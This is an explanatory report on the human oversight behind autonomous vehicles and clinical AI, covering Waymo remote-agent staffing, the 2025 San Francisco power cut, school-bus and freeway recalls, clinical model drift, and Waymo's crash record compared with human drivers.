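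A clinic needs many seeded cases to get a useful measurement. If a reviewer catches 36 of 40 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 96%. The cases must also resemble the errors the software actually makes. Seeding obvious mistakes would overstate the catch rate, and a clinic can't seed kinds of error that haven't been discovered yet.

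Rotation and changes to the order of work aim to prevent fatigue. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) tested one such change in English breast screening, in a trial with nearly 1.2 million women. Two people read each batch of mammograms, and in half of the batches the second person read them in reverse order, so that the two would not be tired during the same images. This made no difference to detection, as readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with the reversed order and 0.87% with the usual one. They also did not find fewer cancers towards the end of a batch, so Bainbridge's half-hour limit may not apply to trained people who must actively judge each image. It is more likely to apply to a supervisor watching a car drive itself correctly for hours. The trial did not test rotating supervisors between tasks.

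Vaccaro and colleagues found that explaining the AI's answer or showing its confidence did not significantly affect the performance of human–AI teams. Dratsch nevertheless suggested to RSNA that showing the probability of each answer, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable could reduce automation bias, though his experiment tested none of these measures. An explanation can help a reviewer who has time to check it against the image, but a plausible explanation of a wrong answer could also make that answer more convincing.

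To counter deskilling, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. Bainbridge similarly suggested in 1983 that operators should control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. She thought they should learn general problem-solving strategies, because nobody can rehearse an unforeseen fault. The separate records would be cheap to keep, and a hospital could use them to detect a fall like the Polish one within months. But patients might get a worse examination on days when the software is off, so a simulator may be better for some of the practice.

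## Staffing for many requests at once

Robotaxi companies can normally share a few remote agents among many cars because the cars need help at different times. A power cut or a software fault can make hundreds of cars need help at once, and even an agent who gives sound answers can't help a car until someone opens its request.

### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo disclosed that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The 70 include the American team that deals with collisions and emergency crews.

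Together, 70 agents can give 4,200 minutes of attention an hour. If all 3,000 cars are running, that is at most 1.4 minutes per car per hour, or about 2.3% of driving time. Some cars are always parked or charging, so the limit for a moving car is higher. The limit per ride doesn't depend on how many cars are moving. Over a week, 70 agents can give about 706,000 minutes, and Waymo's cars were giving more than 400,000 rides a week, so agents could spend at most about 1.8 minutes on each ride on average.

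Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* treats the staffing figure as a clue to how often the cars request help. The clue is weak because the agents could be busy nearly all the time or hardly at all. If the whole fleet stopped for remote assistance as often as Waymo's Californian cars did in the third quarter of 2026, at 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, it would make about two stops a minute over 4 million miles a week. If each stop took an agent one minute, only about two of the 70 agents would be busy with stops at any moment. The others would be handling requests that don't count as stops, doing longer tasks or waiting for work, and the staffing figure doesn't show how much time goes to each.

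### How a queue gets out of hand

Call centre planners start from the offered load, the number of requests arriving per minute multiplied by the average minutes each one takes. This is the number of agents needed just to keep up. The table assumes 70 agents, requests that arrive independently and an average handling time of one minute.

| Requests per minute | Load as a share of capacity | Average wait |
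|---|---|---|
| 35 | 50% | Practically none |
| 63 | 90% | 2 to 3 seconds |
| 69 | 99% | About 50 seconds |
| 77 | 110% | Keeps growing; about 6 minutes after an hour |

Waiting times barely rise until the agents are almost fully occupied, so quick answers on ordinary days are weak evidence that a company could handle a surge in requests.

The assumption that cars need help independently of one another matters even more. If each of 3,000 cars needs an agent 1% of the time, about 30 agents are busy on average. With independent requests, that number would usually stay between about 18 and 42, and a company with 70 agents would almost never run short. But if 1,000 cars each send a one-minute request at the same moment, 70 agents need about 14 minutes to clear them, and the average car waits about 7 minutes. Cars in unaffected cities also wait if they share the same agents.

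The delay can also lead to more requests, because a car waiting in a junction blocks other cars, which may then ask for help. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor sorting of requests can cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone. If one robotaxi is blocking five others, an agent should free that one first, but a system that treats each car separately may not detect that it is blocking the rest.

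### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that they should go. Waymo's lawyer said at a January hearing that the company had adopted this cautious rule early in its deployment (CPUC, *Reporter's Transcript*, 2026). The rule had worked in smaller power cuts.

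Staffing was also adequate for the first few hours of this outage. In a filing to the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), Waymo (2026) reports that traffic signals began failing around noon, but requests did not greatly exceed their normal volume until about 5 pm. Agents then took longer to answer, and some cars waited at junctions for a response. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

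Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area, and the fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. Both KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transport authority, SFCTA, wrongly describe the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. The number of stops is also an imperfect measure of the overload, because it includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, as Waymo points out, and leaves out waits shorter than two minutes. The filing doesn't include the number of requests or the length of the queue.

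Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) claims that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Most crossings evidently went well, but a small share of failures was enough to block streets because the failures happened close together in time and place.

City records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) list 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six the Saturday before. Waymo cars blocked public transport in seven of the 42. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped taking passengers, because suspending the service didn't clear its cars off the road.

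Emergency dispatchers also had to wait for Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on hold for most of a 53-minute call. Meanwhile, a stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The city had a similar but smaller problem in June 2025, when dispatchers called five times without getting an effective response and the mayor had to text the company.

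Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That is a fair description of the overload, but engineers had also chosen to let a car wait in a junction for its answer. Smith thinks a car should arguably count as Level 3 if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. Tesla (2026) told the regulator that its cars completed every ride that day. Each of those cars had a driver with no other car to attend to.

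### After the power cut

Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and its staff can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need to send fewer requests. The company also told city supervisors in March that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but would not say how many people it had added.

The next two surges had different causes, so marking a region as blacked out would not have helped. On 4 July 2026, crowds and traffic for a fireworks show immobilised more than 30 Waymo cars in the show's only parking area and trapped city shuttles, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). Some cars ran out of charge, Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, so an answer from a remote agent could no longer have moved them. On 18 November, floodwater stopped several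 more cars, and Waymo paused its San Francisco service at around 11 am, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

### A fleet that stops without asking

The cars in Wuhan seem to have failed in another way. Police there began receiving reports at 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026 that Baidu's Apollo Go taxis were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global (2026). Reuters (2026) reports that a traffic officer put the number at 100 or more, out of over 1,000 in the city. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes cars stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides.

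The doors opened, but GDN Online reports that some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. They also had trouble getting advice. The Star's *Wuhan police* (2026) mentions a video of unanswered calls to the company, and one passenger told a journalist that it took her half an hour to get through. Police and company staff got everyone out without injuries.

Police blamed a "system failure". Customer service staff mentioned network problems, according to EVMagz, but Baidu had not confirmed this. If the network did fail, extra remote staff could not have helped, because Apollo Go's remote workers need that connection to reach and drive the cars. The stoppage is therefore a better reason to test what a car does when it is cut off than to hire more remote staff. Baidu stopped its Wuhan service, and China froze new robotaxi licences while officials investigated, according to ArenaEV's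 *Why China just put the brakes on new electric robotaxis*.

### Firefighters as roadside assistance

When a company's staff can't move a stuck car, the nearest police officer or firefighter often has to. San Francisco's firefighters first try hand signals. If those fail, they speak to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release the controls so that a firefighter can drive it away. During the power cut, a crew sent to the burning substation had to do this before other fire engines could get in.

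Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved that day, while the city counts at least four such incidents and believes staff were too busy to record them all. Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks collected 62. Firefighters moved few cars, but they did so on a day when the fire department received 58% more calls than average.

Bus drivers and police also have to deal with stalled robotaxis on ordinary days. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that San Francisco's bus drivers have recorded more than 100 problems with Waymo cars. It cites an estimate by Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, that each delay takes about 20 minutes to resolve. Police in Austin have learned to knock on the window of an empty car to make it call for support. Smith argues that cities are in effect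 subsidising the operators. A company that counts only its own agents will underestimate how much human help its cars need.

### When hospitals share the same software

Clinical software usually escalates cases to people who already have a full day's work. Suppose a group of hospitals uses one program that passes 500 of every 10,000 cases to specialists. At six minutes each, these take 50 hours to review. If a faulty update lowers the program's confidence scores and it passes on 2,000 cases instead, the reviews take 200 hours. The hospitals can't easily lend each other specialists, because they all have the same problem at the same time.

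Covid-19 caused such a surge in alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong et al., 2021) found that daily alerts from a widely used program rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Alerts per patient therefore more than doubled while staff were dealing with a new disease. If many alerts are false, staff may also start to dismiss them quickly and miss a true one.

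A shared computer system can also fail everywhere at once. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals in several countries postponed treatment, and many English general practices lost access to patients' records.

Neither case involved autonomous clinical AI. If such software failed, people would also have to take back the cases it had been handling. If a program reports 15% of a hospital's chest X-rays and then stops working, the radiologists have 18% more to read. If it reports 44%, as it might for referrals from general practitioners, they have 79% more. A hospital that had cut its radiology staff because the software normally did this work would have no one to do the extra reading. Urgent X-rays can't wait, but routine ones can wait a day or two, which gives a hospital time that a robotaxi company doesn't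 have.

### Four ways to prepare

Reducing the number of requests is the cheapest remedy on an ordinary day. Halving the requests reduces the load on each agent as much as doubling the staff. Jain, Waymo's director of product management, said that the cars no longer need to contact an agent at dark traffic lights during a regional power cut (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This removes a safety check. A car that mistakes a working signal for a dead one could drive through a red light, so the company has to be sure that the power is out. It also has to foresee each cause of a surge in requests.

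Reserve staff can help when nobody foresaw the cause of a surge, provided the cars can still communicate. Clearing 1,000 one-minute requests in two minutes would take 500 agents, 430 more than Waymo had on duty. Keeping those 430 on duty around the clock would add about 11 minutes of paid staff time per ride. People on call cost less but arrive later. Growth helps somewhat, because a larger company can share more agents between cities. At the February ratio, a fleet of 20,000 cars would have about 470 agents, enough to clear the same local surge in a little over two minutes. However, more of its cars would probably be in that city, and a software fault could affect all 20,000.

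A safer default would make a long wait less harmful. A car could clear the junction and pull over before it asks for help, or while it waits. This requires better software and a place to stop, which a car may not find in a crowd like the one on 4 July. The passenger also loses time. Where it works, a safer default is still the most valuable of the four, because it protects people even if no agent answers.

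The last remedy is to withdraw the fleet in stages. During the power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and then brought them back to their depots in waves. Recalling them all at once could have made the overload worse. If each of the 829 cars had crossed ten dark junctions on its way back, the fleet would have made over 8,000 such crossings, more than it actually made all day. Shutting down early leaves fewer cars to bring back, but it also strands people who were counting on a ride, and false alarms will trigger some of these shutdowns.

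San Francisco wants regulators to make operators practise their emergency plans with local agencies, but the CPUC has so far asked for less. Before it approved Waymo's expansion in August 2026, its staff requested a description of the company's procedures for major disruptions, and CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) found the reply responsive. Unlike a written procedure, a joint exercise could show how long a dispatcher would spend on hold and test whether Waymo can meet California's new 30-second limit for answering such calls.

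## Correcting failures after release

Remote staff and rescue crews deal with one failure at a time. To stop a failure from happening again, a company has to change the system, which can introduce a new failure. Waymo's trouble with stopped school buses appears to have started with such a change.

### How a repair works

Somebody has to notice a failure before it can be corrected, and that is harder when nothing crashes. On 22 September 2025, Waymo's monitoring detected a car that had slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then driven on before the bus pulled in its stop arm, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta case from the press, according to its *Waymo AV drives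 around a stopped school bus* (2025), and thought earlier cases were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

Engineers then try to reproduce the failure. They can replay the car's sensor recordings through the software and vary the details until they find the trigger. Waymo traced its failure to a feature that keeps its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A car waiting for a school bus moved off if it judged that it might be in the way. The feature had been there for some time without causing this problem. Then a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions, and the cars began to conclude wrongly that they were blocking someone.

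Developers can correct a failure by writing a rule, training the system further, or both. A rule is quick to write and easy to check, but it covers only the situation its author described. Training on more examples may help with similar situations that nobody listed, but it can also change how the car behaves in other situations. Waymo changed its software to prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way.

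Before releasing an update, engineers rerun old cases to look for side effects. They may also send it to a few cars first. Suppose an update adds a fault that shows up once in a million miles, and 5% of a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week receives it. Those cars drive 200,000 miles in the first week, so they have an 18% chance of encountering the fault, compared with 98% if the whole fleet had the update. A staged release exposes fewer people to a bad update, but it is a poor way to find rare faults. Waymo's August release did not reach most of the fleet until mid-September, and the first known incident came about a week later.

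Waymo's safety committee decided on 30 October to send out the repair without waiting for the next scheduled release. All the cars had it by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known incident. The recall of 3,067 vehicles followed on 10 December. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains why the recall also came after the repair in an earlier case. American law requires a company to report a safety defect even if it has already fixed it, so a robotaxi recall often takes no car off the road.

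### School buses after the recall

The last step is to watch for the failure to return, which takes longer when the failure was rare. Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025, or about one every four days. At that rate, there would have been a 5% chance of 12 days without a citation even if the repair had done nothing. Twelve such days would therefore have been fair evidence of some improvement, but it would have taken about 120 to show that the rate had fallen by 90%.

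The violations continued. Austin's school district had documented 19 by 24 November, when an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had a suitable fix (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). By late January the count was 23, according to Education Week (2026). The NTSB is investigating the 12 January case and another from 14 January, which involved a bus on a special-needs route.

KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that in December, Waymo's Mauricio Peña claimed the update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. That could be true even if the cars committed further violations, because human drivers pass stopped buses too. Checking the claim would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars had encountered.

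On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. If its list includes the 12 citations, at least 13 incidents came after the repair.

The repair may still have removed the fault it was written for, since the same violation can have other causes. On 12 January, for example, the car moved off after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. Engineers count a repair as successful when it removes one cause, but a child crossing the road is in the same danger whatever the cause. NHTSA is investigating what caused the later incidents.

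Waymo later told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. At the old rate, Waymo would have received more than 35 in the roughly five months of school during that period. If bus cameras and the police kept recording violations as before, this is strong evidence that the problem has become much rarer. It also means that the November 2025 repair was not enough on its own.

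### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo went through the same cycle on freeways with a worse result. The dates up to June come from the amended NHTSA *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted on 2 July.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has better information about closures |
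| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day |
| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 June | New software starts to reach the cars |
| 25 June | Cars begin to return to freeways |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven more incidents in closed freeway lanes |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280 |
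| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 17 November | The order becomes public, and news of a nationwide freeway pause follows |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second freeway recall and announces it the next day |

In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, a passenger in one of the May incidents said that his car sped up among construction signs with police in the distance, and that he thought he and his fiancée would die.

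Waymo attributed the May incidents to cars that gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. The June software was meant to correct both faults and slow the car whenever it detected possible roadworks. Eleven incidents followed, according to Waymo's November filing as summarised in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. One involved three cars on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter dates this to 5 November, while the filing dates a group of three incidents to 9 November, so these may be separate events.

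The June repair may have helped somewhat, despite the eleven incidents in 40 days. Waymo had more cars by then and had added freeway rides in Austin in September, so the cars probably met more closures. Nobody outside the company knows how many closures they handled correctly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) still concluded that the repair was inadequate. It did not need a precise rate to do so, because people work on foot in these lanes. In its order, the DMV calls the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order stays in force until Waymo shows that the cars can detect and respond to roadworks and emergency vehicles. The DMV has given no timetable.

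The second freeway recall covers 4,488 vehicles and had no software remedy when Waymo filed it. For now, Waymo is keeping the vehicles off freeways. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

A separate recall on the same day concerned officers who direct traffic by hand, and this one followed a crash. On 8 May, an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car pulled forward into another vehicle. Waymo finished sending out the correction on 6 November, six months after the crash, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

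### Why remote staff could not prevent it

A car that misses a closure sign has nothing to trigger a request for help. If it instead gives too much weight to another hazard, it can still have high confidence in its plan and so not request help. Even a prompt request might have come too late, because a car at 60 miles an hour covers about 130 metres in five seconds.

Waymo's June changes partly took account of this. The company gave its cars better information about planned closures, which works even when a car misses the signs, but only if road agencies publish the closure in advance and the car receives it in time. Waymo also let remote staff do more once a car was inside a closed zone, which may shorten an incursion but can't prevent it.

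Neither maps nor the June software helps much with a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in this manoeuvre, police cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold back the traffic behind them. Maps can't show a traffic break in advance, and the June software improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. On Interstate 280, an officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo car to slow it down. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break when he first met one, but despite his confusion he slowed and stayed behind the police. A supervisor behind the wheel of the Waymo car could have done the same, and Waymo's freeway tests again have one.

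A company can also use the first incident to warn its other cars. If the seven cars on 18 May entered the same closure one after another, a quick report of the first entry could have kept the other six away. This requires someone to notice it within minutes, even though the car has reported no problem.

### Clinical software in a changing hospital

A clinical program can get worse even if nobody changes it, because its accuracy depends on patients, scanners, laboratory tests and record-keeping, all of which change. Engineers call this performance drift. Moving the program to another hospital can have the same effect immediately.

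The best-known warning comes from a sepsis prediction program made by Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, and the program missed 1,709 of the cases (67%), although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the program scored the first higher 63% of the time, whereas Epic had reported 76% to 83%. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the program before using it. That is a fair point about the alert threshold, but changing the threshold would not improve the 63%.

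*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the same program in April 2020, because the change in patients during the pandemic had set off false alerts. In 2022, Epic revised the program and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data, as STAT reported in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

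Equipment can affect a program's results as much as patients do. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) tested a commercial mammogram program on past cases from a British screening service. At its default threshold, the program would have recalled 48% of women for further tests, while the service actually recalled 5%. A threshold set for the site reduced the program's rate to 13%. A software upgrade to the mammography machines then roughly tripled that rate, although the program itself had not changed.

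A clinic would notice a threefold rise in recalls within days. If a program missed more cancers while recalling the usual number of women, the clinic might not notice for a year or two, until the missed cancers appeared. In the meantime, hospitals can monitor the data going into a program for changes. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their monitor could detect harmful changes, for example in laboratory tests or in where patients were admitted from, without waiting for outcomes. A model that predicts deaths performed better during the pandemic when it was retrained each time the monitor raised an alarm. The test used past records, so it doesn't show that a hospital would have acted on the alarms.

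Medical recalls also tend to come early. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recalls among 950 FDA-authorised devices. Only 60 devices were involved, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common problem was a wrong diagnosis or measurement, and most of the recalled devices had not gone through a clinical trial. However, faults are more likely to be found in devices that many hospitals use, so a device with no recalls may simply have few users.

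Gradual drift in an AI device's performance is unlikely to show up in adverse event reports. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examined the FDA's database of these reports and found that nearly all those about AI devices concerned a handful of products. Staff report an event when they connect an injury with a device, so if a program's miss rate rises slowly from 5% to 8%, they have no particular event to report.

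Repairing a medical device can also be slower than updating a car. Waymo updated its whole fleet in 12 days, while a device change that could significantly affect safety normally needs a new FDA review. To address this, the FDA issued final guidance in December 2024 on predetermined change control plans. In such a plan, a manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make and the data and tests it will use for each, and assesses the risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another review, as long as the product keeps its intended use. For example, the maker of an eye-screening program could agree in advance to retrain it for a new camera and release the new version only if it passed a specified test.

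Such a plan works well for drift, which is expected even when its timing is not, but poorly for new kinds of failure, because nobody can describe in advance how to repair a problem they have not yet seen. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice when a repair is due. In September 2025 the FDA was still asking the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use.

### Whether rare failures are becoming rarer

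Optimists argue that every mile driven and every repair leaves fewer surprises, and that simulation and larger models speed this up. The recent school bus record supports the first claim. Simulation helps because engineers can turn one recorded failure into thousands of variations, with the cones or the bus in different places, and test a repair against all of them.

Larger models could help more, since they may handle situations that nobody listed. Hogan managed the traffic break because he knew what police cars usually mean, and a model trained on text and images from many sources might have learned this too. In *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo described a part of its software that draws on Google's Gemini models for this purpose. In Waymo's example, a lane is physically clear but a vehicle is burning beside it, and the software can recognise that the car should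 go another way.

The published measurements are encouraging but modest. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo used about 500,000 hours of driving data and found that prediction error falls as a power law of the computing used in training. Each tenfold increase in computing therefore cuts the error by the same proportion. If that proportion were a fifth, halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much computing. The error is an average over all driving, so rare cases hardly affect it. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) measures performance on difficult cases directly. Its model reasons in words before it chooses a path, and it planned up to 12% more accurately on these cases than a version that only predicts the path. That gain is useful but would not be enough to return a fleet to California's freeways. Larger versions of the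 model did better than smaller ones.

The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) links the company's expansion to a steady supply of situations its cars aren't prepared to handle. Waymo's recalls fit this pattern. The first three rows of the table below come from KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes*.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars got wrong |
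|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Movement of a towed vehicle |
| Later in 2024 | More than 670 | Utility pole |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Chains and gates |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped school buses |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Floodwater on faster roads |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Freeway construction zones |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Closed freeway lanes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Officers directing traffic |

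If the two freeway recalls count as one kind, six of the eight recalls are the only ones of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate then gives a 75% chance that the next recall will be for a new kind of problem. If the pole, chains and gates also count as one kind, the estimate falls to 50%. Eight recalls are far too few for a precise estimate, but they give little sign that new kinds of problems are running out at Waymo.

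Waymo's recalls don't show that its cars are getting worse. The number of vehicles in a recall grew tenfold, while the number of recalls rose from two in 2024 to four in 2026. A larger fleet encounters more kinds of failure even if each car is safer than before, and regulators now watch Waymo more closely. Koopman's heavy-tail argument implies that new kinds of failure will keep appearing for a long time, but expansion into new cities and onto freeways would have the same effect.

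Large models also complicate repairs. The school bus fault appeared after a general change to how the cars predict other road users, the sort of change that should help with unforeseen situations. A bigger model may handle more rare cases but fail at one that the old model handled, and the company may not find out until the update has reached thousands of cars.

Public evidence indicates that known failures become rarer, though sometimes only after several repairs. Whether new kinds of failure are becoming rarer is still unknown. The most useful data would be failures per encounter for each software version, such as incursions per closed lane encountered or violations per stopped school bus encountered. Companies would also need to report which failures were new and which had returned after a repair.

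Failure counts for each city would help show why a fleet's total isn't falling. Suppose a fleet has 100 serious failures a year and still has 100 after it doubles its mileage. If its original cities now account for 30 of them on the same mileage as before, the software is improving and the other 70 come from expansion. If the original cities still account for all 100, repairs are barely keeping up with new problems even on familiar roads. Hospitals could likewise compare sites that have used a program for years with sites that have just installed it.

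Larger models need a separate test on rare situations recorded after their training ended, because earlier cases may have been in the training data and could inflate the score. The developer should run the old and new models on the same cases and publish both the total score and the cases that only the old model got right.

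## Deciding whether the human can be withdrawn

A supervisor in a car, a remote agent and a doctor who signs prescriptions do different jobs, so evidence that one can be withdrawn doesn't show that the others can. Whoever decides needs to know how outcomes compare with current practice, how often people still intervene and why, how common severe errors could be even if none has appeared yet, and who is responsible for any harm if the decision is wrong. Waymo has published far more about outcomes than any other operator, and Utah's prescription pilot has a written plan for reducing its doctors' role.

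### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, where its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
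| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that operators must file with NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault. The human crash rate comes from police records and estimates of miles driven, both for passenger vehicles on the same kinds of road in the same areas. Waymo then adjusts that rate for the districts where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense parts of a city.

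The comparison counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes, because when two human drivers collide, the miles of both are in the total. The average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's rate with human crashes per mile would make Waymo look nearly twice as bad as it should.

For crashes with any injury, Waymo also raises the figure for human drivers, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of such crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the expected number of crashes falls to about 700 and the reduction to 74%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

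Three serious crashes is a small number, but the reduction is too large for chance to explain. The 95% confidence interval for a count of 3 runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of between 85% and 99%.

The percentage reductions depend on the human drivers as well as the cars. Waymo had fewer injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix (0.56) than in San Francisco (0.67), but its reduction was 71% in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco, where the human rate is more than three times as high. The benefit also varies with the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 88 and 169.

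### Outside checks and objections

Quartz, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that critics want more independent evaluation because much of the data comes from Waymo or from studies with its partners. Waymo replies that anyone can repeat its calculation because it publishes the mileage and the federal report number of each crash. Other researchers could find an arithmetic error or an unfair choice of crashes, but they still have to rely on Waymo's mileage figures.

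Waymo's researchers have also published the method in peer-reviewed papers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of them. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes. The second covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction at intersections. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* itself compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars from all reporting companies with the mix among human drivers, which doesn't require mileage data. Its findings on intersections agree with Waymo's, but its method can't show whether driverless cars crash less often overall.

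Insurance claims are a useful second source because they depend partly on who was at fault. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a comparison covering 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the results as 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Swiss Re was not fully independent, though an insurer has a financial reason to get claim rates right. A smaller study of 3.8 million miles has appeared in a journal, but Waymo still lists the larger one as under review.

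The human benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a careful driver in a new car might do much better. Waymo says it wants to measure its effect on traffic as it is. Swiss Re's comparison with newer cars partly answers the objection, since the reductions were still 86% and 90%. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly. But even if careful drivers would have had only half of the 58 serious crashes over the same distance, Waymo's 3 would still be about 90% fewer.

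Waymo's cars also sometimes travel with nobody inside to injure, and Waymo accepts that this explains part of the reduction in injuries. But it has a good answer, which is that airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which an airbag opened fell by the same 82%.

The objection about where the cars drive is stronger. The comparison covers mapped city streets in places with little snow, and leaves out freeways. It also doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The figures therefore strongly support letting the cars continue on those streets, but provide almost no evidence about driving in a snowy city or on the freeways where California has barred them.

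### What the crash figures leave out

The crash record reflects both the cars and the people who support them. Remote agents answered questions throughout those 271 million miles, and other staff suspended service in storms and collected stranded cars. The figures therefore support withdrawing the supervisor from the driver's seat, but they don't show how the cars would perform without the remote agents.

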